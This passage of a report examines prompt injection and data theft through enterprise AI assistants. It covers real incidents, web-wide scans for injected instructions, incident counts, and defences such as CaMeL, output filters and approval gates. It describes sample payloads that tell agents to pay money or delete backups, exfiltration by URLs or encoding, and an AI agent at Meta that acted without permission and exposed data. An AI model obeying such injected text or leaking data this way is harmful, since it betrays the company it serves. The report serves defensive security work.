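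Carroll and Curry reported that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says the pair downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal information. It also says most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal details. If so, 64 million is closer to the number of records than to the number of people.

Paradox.ai is confident that nobody else used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. That offers less reassurance about the record-number flaw, which Carroll and Curry say any McHire account with access to an inbox could have exploited. Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of their report. It acknowledged that none of its penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had found the problem.

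### Stolen keys to connected systems

An attacker with a stolen password that works doesn't need a flaw in the product. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware on a Paradox.ai developer's device took hundreds of passwords in June 2025. The incident was unrelated to Carroll and Curry's work. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large customers, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

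AI products add another kind of key, the access token. When a company connects an assistant to its customer database, the database issues a token to the assistant's vendor, usually through a system called OAuth. The token is a string of characters that lets the assistant in without a password. Anyone who obtains it can generally read whatever the assistant could read, and the vendor holds tokens for all its customers in one place.

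In August 2025, attackers used such tokens to steal data from many companies at once. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI sales assistant made by the company Salesloft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the vendor's account of how the attackers got them. Between March and June, they had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connected services.

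*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known export.

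Estimates of the number of victims grew quickly. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) first reported possible unauthorised access to a small number of customers' data. Cyber Jill's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that Larsen, an analyst at Google, soon put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700. Some of those may have lost nothing, but individual companies have confirmed losses. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in its stolen data. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. Tenable, a security company, found that an intruder had accessed part of some customers' information, including subject lines and initial descriptions.

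The attackers did not need to message Drift's chatbot, and Salesforce says its core platform had no flaw. Testing the chatbot would not have shown a customer how well Salesloft protected the tokens. The customer did control how much data each token could access. Larsen and colleagues note that in Google Workspace, the attackers could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. If the pump manufacturer connects the purchasing assistant to its contract archive for a trial and forgets to disconnect it afterwards, the vendor may still hold a working token for the archive.

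Salesloft took ordinary security measures, none of which involved the AI. It replaced its customers' tokens and its own passwords, improved its logging, and limited the privileges of its internal accounts.

### Data within reach and data taken

| Case | Data within reach | What someone is confirmed to have seen or taken |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot labels | Labelled emails in Sent and Drafts folders | Copilot summarised some, with no sign that an unauthorised person saw them |
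| Asana connector | Project data of about 1,000 customers | Nothing confirmed |
| McKinsey's Lilli | 46.5 million chat messages, by CodeWall's count | Some live data, including an employee identifier, by CodeWall's account |
| McHire | Up to 64 million chat records | Seven records, five with personal details |
| Salesloft Drift | Connected data of possibly more than 700 organisations | Large exports from many Salesforce accounts |

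The largest number in the table is from a case where researchers downloaded seven records. Drift had by far the largest confirmed theft, but Google's account of it doesn't include a total number of records. Headline figures are therefore a poor guide to actual harm, although they do indicate how much harm was possible if a criminal had gained access first.

"Nothing" in the last column also depends on how well each company could check. McKinsey brought in a forensics firm. Asana offered customers logs of their own users' activity, but each customer had to review them. The Drift attackers deleted the jobs they had used to query Salesforce, and investigators could reconstruct the theft only because the underlying logs survived.

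### What a better model would prevent

A better model could help most with excess permissions. If the assistant could identify the user as a buyer and the foundry plan as a management document, it might decline to summarise the plan or warn someone that the file was open to everyone. A model might also have detected the confidential label on an email, or another company's name in a list of Asana tasks. But in each case, it could have acted only after the software had given it text that it should not have received.

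Improving the assistant's model would not have stopped the other three incidents. CodeWall directly accessed Lilli's database, and the Drift attackers directly accessed customers' Salesforce accounts. McHire's chatbot resisted Carroll and Curry's attempts to manipulate it, but they then accessed McHire's records directly.

Better models change who finds such flaws. CodeWall says McKinsey had been using Lilli for more than two years and that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing. CodeWall's agent took two hours, and the company's founder told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage. A vendor could run a similar agent against its own product before every release, but a criminal could also run one for the same $20. Ordinary flaws around AI products are therefore likely to be found sooner than they used to be.

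## Real attacks and surveys of organisations

Criminals stole data through Salesloft Drift, but only researchers are known to have exploited the prompt injection flaws in Copilot, Agentforce and Rovo. Criminals may have used those flaws, or similar ones, without anyone reporting it. Security companies and academics have looked for signs of such attacks by scanning the public web for injected instructions and collecting incident reports. Companies have also answered surveys, but most of these cover what the companies fear rather than what has happened to them.

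### Injected instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the most detailed scan, covers 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They reviewed the matches because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Censys and Shodan, which index computers connected to the internet, supplied about 3,300 more.

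Site operators had placed 78% of these injections on their own sites. More than half of the total, 8,469, were meant to make an AI system produce garbage such as random numbers. About 4,100 were objections to the copying of personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 were meant to expose bots, and 1,500 promoted a product, person or source. Only 13 were attempts to get private information, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt.

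The researchers did not observe any of these texts working on a real company's AI. They gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%, and closed-source models such as GPT did so in five of 800. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then obeyed it. Some pages were too long for the smaller models, which then gave no usable answer, and this probably lowered the rate. The models only had to write a summary, so the test does not show what an agent with tools would have done.

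Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for phrases common in prompt injections, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advertising, advice on how to summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number aimed to steal data, but the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google saw little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had made public in 2025.

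Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and criminals can use agents to prepare attacks cheaply.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, searched data collected by its own products and described 13 cases. In one, a scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 attempts to convince an AI ad checker that a compliance team had already approved the ad. The company knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an ad checker in use. It grades severity by the attacker's intent, so a hidden line that tells an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever reads it.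 Destructive attempts like this make up 14.2% of its detections. Text addressed to an AI isn't always hostile. For example, the company's own article opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it quotes.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites by searching for four phrases. One tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tells it to delete what appears to be a backup folder. Others seem less serious. One asks for a poem about corn, and another is labelled "AI funnies" by its author. A third asks for a secret key but also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest.

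Sewani writes that every case ends with an AI agent taking a real-world action, but reports no such action and names no victim. Palo Alto Networks also lists the PayPal page, so combining the two companies' findings would count it twice. In a press article, *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, Freestone (2026) cited Google and Forcepoint when writing that attackers were now using the technique against AI systems in production, but neither company had reported a successful attack.

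These searches are much better at finding crude attacks than careful ones. They look for well-known phrases, which the emails that got past Copilot's defences avoided. They also cover only public web pages, whereas the attacks on Copilot began with emails, documents and links. A hostile website could also show its injection only to certain AI agents and give everyone else a clean page. The scans are good evidence that injections on public pages were rare and mostly clumsy until early 2026, but poor evidence of how many suppliers have hidden one in an offer.

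The situation may also have changed since then. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way.

### Counting incidents

The scans found hostile text, not thefts. Several organisations keep lists of AI security incidents, but they use the word "incident" very loosely.

OWASP's round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026 lists eight major incidents, only one of which received a CVE, so anyone relying on the CVE catalogue would have missed the other seven. Some of these incidents didn't involve a software defect, which is what a CVE describes. In a case covered by SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of data.

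Another of the eight involved no attacker. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that a Meta employee used an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent replied without permission. Acting on its advice exposed large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

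OWASP also chooses which incidents to include and warns that the list is not exhaustive, so one in eight may not be the share of all AI incidents that receive a CVE. The totals depend heavily on what the compiler counts. OWASP (2026) describes its latest top-ten list of risks as drawing on thousands of real-world incidents, yet its round-up for the second quarter of that year contains six selected cases. OWASP (2025) says that an earlier round-up, which includes a deepfake voice scam aimed at banks and a flaw in Nvidia software, mixes documented exploits with research findings.

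The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classes leaks through Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, as an incident because someone had exploited the flaws and data had got out. A researcher's demonstration can also meet both conditions. The monitor also has an entry for CoSnitch, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), although the leaked password came from Varonis' own test inbox. An entry in the monitor therefore doesn't establish that a company lost anything.

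The lists also mix attacks by AI with attacks on AI. In the Mexican case, AI was the attackers' tool, and the victims need not have used any AI. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first breach of this kind in September. In November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but considered them faster and cheaper than earlier attacks, not new in kind. In prompt injection, the victim's own assistant does the damage, so a rise in AI-assisted hacking is not evidence that prompt injection has become more common.

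None of the scans or incidents described here is a confirmed case of criminals stealing a company's data by injecting instructions into its AI. Such thefts may well have happened, but the public evidence for them is limited, especially compared with the evidence that the technique works when researchers try it.

### What companies report in surveys

According to Collard's *Beware the poisoned prompt*, 87% of respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells security training. The figure reflects opinions about the risk's growth, not its size. A risk that rises from two cases a year to six is growing faster than one that rises from 10,000 to 15,000, but is still far smaller. The category also covers vulnerabilities other than prompt injection.

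In an August 2025 survey by Okta, which sells software for managing access rights, 78% of security leaders said that controlling access and permissions was their main security concern about "non-human identities", such as AI agents, according to ITPro.

A survey by SailPoint, another seller of such software, came closer to counting events. ITPro reports that 39% of the survey's respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 32% said agents had downloaded inappropriate data. If the answers are accurate, agents have gone beyond their limits at many companies. However, an agent can do this without an attacker, by mistake or because someone gave it too many permissions. A company with one harmless lapse also counts the same in these percentages as a company with hundreds of serious ones.

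Survey answers depend on what companies can see, so a company that records everything its agents do may report more incidents than one that records nothing, even if its agents behave better. The SailPoint figures are evidence that companies have trouble controlling agents, but they don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds or what it costs.

### Few successes or few traces

The expected number of publicly confirmed thefts can be written as

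N = A × s × d × r

where A is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that succeed, d is the share of successful attacks that someone detects, and r is the share of detected attacks that become public. A small N can therefore have very different causes, as these invented figures show.

| | Attempts | Share that succeed | Thefts | Share detected | Share of those made public | Public cases |
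|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks succeed | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| Successful attacks leave little trace | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |

There is good evidence that s is low for crude attacks on the best current models. Criminals may also have had little reason to try, which would make A low. Google notes that criminals weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. The Drift thieves used stolen tokens to take data from many companies, so they didn't have to fool a model.

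However, improvements in models cannot explain why so few cases came to light in 2025. Copilot was vulnerable to EchoLeak for the first months of that year, and simple injections worked on many other products. Perhaps few criminals were interested, few companies had given their assistants enough access to make an attack worthwhile, or some attacks succeeded unnoticed.

That last possibility is realistic because several attacks that researchers demonstrated would have been hard to notice. The user saw a normal answer, and in some cases the data left through Microsoft's own servers. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that changes to Lilli's system prompts would have left none of the usual traces.

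Leaks can continue even when nobody is trying to hide them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file, so it read far more of the computer's settings than it needed and exposed working passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. An attacker who tells an assistant not to mention a leak could presumably keep it going for at least as long.

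Large thefts are harder to keep secret, because criminals who steal data from hundreds of companies usually try to sell it or demand a ransom. Investigators discovered the Drift theft even though the attackers had deleted some of the evidence. Large thefts through prompt injection have therefore probably been rare, but the number of small ones is unknown. If a rival supplier learned what the pump manufacturer pays for castings, it could quote a slightly lower price, and the manufacturer would see nothing suspicious in the offer.

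### Logs that would tell them apart

To find out whether attacks are failing or going unnoticed, a company would need to keep records of

- the text the model read for each request, and where each part came from
- every tool call, including details such as an email's recipient
- every web request that resulted from an answer, including requests by the vendor's servers
- changes to the assistant's memory and standing instructions
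- attacks that a filter or a person blocked.

An organisation can estimate A from the incoming text and the blocked attacks, and s by comparing the hostile texts with what the assistant did next. In the purchasing example, the records would show that the assistant read the fourth offer, searched the contract archive and then emailed an address the buyer had never mentioned. If the company found many hostile offers in its logs but no such emails, attacks would appear to be failing, whereas any such emails that nobody had noticed at the time would mean that some attacks had succeeded undetected.

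These logs would be too long for people to check by hand, but software could search them for emails to unknown recipients or contract prices inside web addresses. An attacker could still disguise the data. Customers also can't access some of the records, such as the record of the request that Bing passed on in the SearchLeak attack.

The company would also have to keep the logs for months, because it may not know what to look for until researchers publish a flaw. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, and logs deleted after 30 days would be of little use for finding out whether anyone had exploited a similar flaw in the meantime. Keeping the logs that long also creates a risk, because they would contain copies of the confidential documents the assistant had read.

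Logs alone do not reveal d, the share of successful attacks that the company detects. The security team could estimate it by staging harmless thefts of fake data without warning the people who monitor the system. If they notice 30 out of 100, d is about 30%. Suppose they then find no real thefts in a year. If thefts occur independently, the 95% upper bound on the expected number per year is

−ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d

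which is about ten. If the monitors had noticed 90 of the staged thefts, the bound would be about three, and if they had noticed only three, it would be about 100. These limits assume that real thefts are as easy to notice as staged ones. An attacker who hides the theft better would make the true limit higher.

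## Designs that limit the damage when the model is fooled

Detecting a theft does not undo it. If the pump manufacturer learns from its logs in March that the purchasing assistant emailed out the castings prices in January, the supplier has already had two months to use them. A company can also assume that the model will sometimes obey a hostile offer, and build the surrounding software so that obeying does little harm. Security then depends mainly on what the software permits, which the company can inspect, and less on how the model reacts to wording nobody has tried yet.

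### Removing one capability

Data theft requires all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so removing any one of them prevents it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes text from untrustworthy sources.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

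Property C is broader than the third part of the trifecta because it includes actions such as making a payment. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

The purchasing assistant has all three properties, and giving up C would limit it the least. Without A, it could not read offers, which is most of its job, or many of the contracts, since suppliers wrote parts of them. Without B, it could compare the offers with each other but not with what the company pays now. Without C, it could still do the whole comparison and draft an email for the buyer to send.

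Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change is one-way. The assistant could first write to suppliers about missing details, then lose its outside connection before it opens the contract archive, but it could not write to the winning supplier afterwards.

If the company has identified every property correctly, a hostile offer cannot make the assistant read private data and send it out. But it is easy to overlook a way for data to leave, as Copilot's font requests and background file processing showed. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as misinformation in the answer, so a hostile offer could still distort the ranking.

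### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which lets an agent keep all three capabilities but controls how it combines them. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and tests it on current models.

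Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing assistant to compare the offers with the current contract and ask the best supplier about lead times.

1. A planning model reads the buyer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no offers. It writes a short program that searches the archive, opens the offers, extracts the prices, picks the best offer and emails that supplier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
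3. When the program needs something from an offer, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns values such as a price or an email address. The white paragraph might make it return a wrong value, but cannot make it search or send anything.
4. The interpreter labels each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. A price difference calculated from a contract and an offer depends on both, and the interpreter keeps track of that.
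5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels and allows or denies the call. The company could deny any email to an outsider whose text depends on the contract archive.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the guarantee from the first three steps control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the actions in a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information. The buyer's plan contains one email, so no offer can make the agent send a second. This guarantee doesn't cover the contents of the email, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels and policies. Someone has to write those policies, and a missing or careless one leaves a gap.

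Suppliers can still influence which part of the plan runs. If the program emails whoever is cheapest, a supplier can get the email by quoting a false price. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the difference between such effects and a real breach by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A question about lead times reveals the company's interest to the supplier, but it isn't a breach because the imaginary agent would have sent it too. An injection that released the contract price would be a breach, because the plan never releases it.

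Payments are harder. *PlanGuard* (2026), a related design, has trouble with requests such as "Pay the bill in the email". A planner that cannot see the email can confirm that the user wants to pay something, but not whom or how much. *CapLite* (2026), designed for small models, does not let values from outside text fill the sensitive parts of a tool call. When its developers removed that check, the task completion rate rose by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Under such a rule, the purchasing assistant could not pay into an account number printed in an offer, so a supplier could not use the offer to slip in a false one. The assistant would need to take the number from the company's own supplier records.

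### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Two 2026 tests measured how many ordinary tasks agents complete with and without CaMeL when nobody attacks. *AutoDojo* used banking, Slack and travel tasks from AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 industrial maintenance tasks. In their setup, a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialist agents, each with its own CaMeL protection.

| Model | Test | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL |
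|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo tasks | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AgentDojo tasks | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | AgentDojo tasks | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AgentDojo tasks | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Industrial tasks | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Industrial tasks | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Industrial tasks | 87.5% | 82.1% |

GPT-5.5 lost only about six of the 112 tasks, and chance could explain much of that difference. Fable 5 lost 24. Stronger models generally write better plans, so the number of lost tasks should fall over time, but Fable 5's result shows that it won't fall with every new model.

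Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If one offer refers to a separate price list, an ordinary agent opens the list, while a CaMeL agent does so only if its program already included that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw fixed programs continue with the wrong data after a specialist agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The purchasing assistant might similarly compare this month's offers with an expired contract without detecting the error.

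In return, CaMeL gives strong protection. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded against it 0% to 1.8% of the time, depending on the model. In the other test, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, CaMeL had little to prevent because the strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. All 949 fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might well have succeeded.

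Benchmarks may also understate how much these designs reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions along the way. AutoDojo's results for Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with permission rules, support this concern. On AgentDojo tasks, Progent reduced completion by about 4 to 11 percentage points. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%.

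However, the loss depends on the design. ROPE checks where the sensitive details of each action came from. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of the same open-ended tasks, and attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. Some of the researchers who built AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

### When protected agents work together

The guarantee for one agent does not automatically extend to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL-protected agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned the extra email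 and sent it.

The researchers' fix sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded, but completion of the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly, and their program inherits a known weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some indirect dependencies between values.

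### Filtering what the model produces

A simpler design leaves the model unchanged and checks its output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks. The chatbot under attack ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had three secrets in its system prompt, including a database access code. A second copy of the model sent it ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting the most successful messages after each round.

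Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Telling the model never to reveal credentials lasted 49 rounds, repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277, and screening the user's messages lasted 39. Short tests would have missed much of this. The defence that later lasted longest leaked only once in its first 250 attacks, and revealed only a minor fragment.

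The output filter leaked nothing. It is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, so no argument can persuade it to make an exception. Deep and colleagues repeated the test three times with the filter alone and three times with all the defences combined, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks, as they describe them, would make 30,000.)

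The scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact text. It counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. The filter therefore blocked almost exactly what the scorer could detect. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter, encoded it or described it in other words could have passed both the filter and the scorer. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The experiment shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but it does not measure how often secrets leaked in another form.

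Another result complicates the paper's conclusion that the model cannot protect itself. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30. The attacks therefore extracted fragments of the prompt but no secret in its exact form. Deep and colleagues work for or with Swept AI, which sells testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

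Exact filtering works well for passwords and access keys, which are long, unusual and easy to list, but much less well for the castings price. A price of $3.80 per kilo could leak as "three eighty", as a percentage of the supplier's own price, or as a request to "beat our current price by 20 cents" beside a target of $3.60. A filter that blocked every 3.80 would also block the comparison the buyer asked for. Even a password can get past an exact filter if it is encoded, and in the CoSnitch attack Copilot encoded one before sending it out.

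The filter also has to cover every route by which secrets can leave the system. In the experiment, the attacker was the chatbot's user and the only route was the reply. An attacker working through a supplier's offer would try to get secrets out through the email tool or an image address. Where possible, it is safer to keep secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. For example, the email software can hold its own password, so the model never needs to see it.

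### Restricting where data can go

The company can limit where any data goes instead of trying to recognise secret data. Software can block emails to unlisted addresses and web requests to unlisted sites, whatever the model outputs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, the email server should enforce the list of recipients. It also says that a check that only gives advice, such as a second model's assessment, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

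A list of approved sites offers less protection if one of them forwards requests, as Teams and Bing did in the Copilot attacks. Meta suggests a stricter rule for its hypothetical travel assistant: it may open addresses from trusted sources, but not addresses it has written itself. This prevents the model from adding the castings price to the end of an address, even for an approved site.

Email is harder because the attacker may be on the list. If the fourth supplier already does business with the company, a message to its registered address passes the check even if it contains the contract price. The company could reduce this risk by letting the assistant send only set questions, with blanks for an item number and a delivery date. That would work for most enquiries about lead times, but not for a negotiation.

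### Whether people read what they approve

Asking the buyer to approve each email keeps the assistant flexible, but it protects the buyer only if they read the emails. The best evidence on whether people check what they approve comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

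According to the website Hyrax, which describes Anthropic's results, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this human problem approval fatigue. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

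The classifier did much better than the people, but it still missed 116 commands, so it reduces the risk without eliminating it. The test came from the company that makes the classifier. It involved programmers checking commands, and a buyer might do better than they did at spotting an odd sentence in a short email.

Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. Some of those plans may have been poor, but the difference from a 3% rejection rate suggests that people think harder about a few larger decisions. The purchasing assistant could therefore compare offers without interruption and ask for approval once, showing the recipient and full text of the email. OpenAI similarly recommends showing reviewers an action's effect and destination, not just the name of a familiar tool.

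Approval can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, so a spending limit would not stop the payment. But nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract, and a rule requiring a person's approval for new commitments would block the renewal.

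### What the purchasing assistant gives up

| Design | Work the assistant loses | What a hostile offer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Sending email | Distort the ranking |
| CaMeL with suitable policies | Steps that nobody could plan in advance | Supply false values and influence choices within the plan |
| Filter for known secrets | Very little | Get prices out in other words |
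| Approved recipients only | Writing to new suppliers | Send prices to a supplier already on the list |
| Buyer approves each email | Working unattended | Get past a buyer who doesn't read closely |

None of these designs stops a supplier from lying about its delivery terms, so the buyer still has to check the facts an expensive order depends on.

The designs interfere least with requests that specify every action, such as "Compare these three offers and draft a question about lead times." A request like "Deal with this morning's offers" lets the suppliers' documents determine what the assistant does, and *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that designs such as CaMeL cannot express tasks of this kind. The tasks that a fixed plan rules out are also often the easiest for an attacker to redirect. AutoDojo found that, on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases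 where the user left the action open and 43.3% where the request specified everything, although there were only 24 open cases.

### Guaranteed limits or trained resistance

Some researchers think only limits outside the model can provide real assurance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that defences based on the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers. According to the paper, separating instructions from data, giving each task only the permissions it needs, and tracking where information goes should eliminate a large share of attacks, although each measure still has unsolved problems. AutoDojo adds that retraining a detector on its attacks would not be a lasting fix, because an attacker could run the same search on the new detector.

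*Learning to Inject* (2026), however, argues that fixed plans sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. Training models to resist attacks can preserve more of it. Models trained with RETA, a method from He and colleagues, resisted most adaptive attacks and kept most of their usefulness, though only small models were tested. Individual attacks on the best commercial models also rarely succeed now. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways. OpenAI warns that if strict controls make legitimate work difficult, employees may turn to tools that their employer doesn't supervise at all.

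Xiang and colleagues take a position between the two. They think agents must be able to revise their plans, since even a routine software error can make a fixed plan useless. They also think some security decisions are too complicated for simple rules, so they would let a model make those decisions but restrict what it sees. For example, a model could judge a proposed change to the plan from a short structured description, without reading the supplier's text. Training a model to resist manipulation in one narrow task should be easier than training it to resist manipulation by every possible document. The compromise is plausible, but they argue for it in a position paper and do not test a finished system.

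Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust a measured attack rate. Suppose, as before, that one offer in a thousand is hostile and a stolen price list costs the pump manufacturer $200,000. If σ is the share of hostile offers that succeed, the expected loss from comparing three offers is

3 × 0.001 × σ × $200,000 = $600σ

Suppose also that CaMeL would prevent this loss but make an additional 5.4% of comparisons fail, as in the GPT-5.5 test. If each failure costs $25 of staff time, CaMeL costs about $1.35 per comparison. At σ = 0.2%, close to the best measured rates for one attempt, the expected loss is $1.20, so CaMeL is not quite worth it. At σ = 2%, the expected loss is $12, and CaMeL is clearly worth it.

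A new kind of attack could suddenly change σ. One that GPT-Red discovered succeeded up to 95% of the time against a commercially available model. If an attack hidden in an offer reached that rate, the expected loss would be $570 per comparison until the vendor fixed the problem. A company that relies on trained resistance assumes that such attacks will be rare and quickly fixed, while one that uses CaMeL pays $1.35 per comparison to avoid depending on that assumption. Blocking outside images and unknown recipients costs far less than either approach, so the company can do both whichever side is right.

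## What audits and acceptance tests can show

The choice between CaMeL and trained resistance depends on σ, the share of hostile offers that succeed. The pump manufacturer doesn't know σ for its purchasing assistant. If the manufacturer asks the vendor for evidence of security, it will probably receive some of the following documents.

| Evidence | Subject | Examiner | Version covered | Is prompt injection normally in scope? |
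|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls for one described system | An independent accounting firm | The service on one date (Type 1) or over a past period (Type 2) | No, unless the vendor lists a control for it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | No particular product version | Only as a risk to manage, without an attack test |
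| Penetration test | The systems named in the contract | Hired security experts | The version running during the test | Only if the contract includes it |
| Bug bounty | Whatever the programme's rules allow | Any researcher who takes part | The live product | It varies by vendor |
| AI red-team report | Usually a model, sometimes a product | The developer, contractors or contest entrants | A named model | Usually |

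### Audits and certificates

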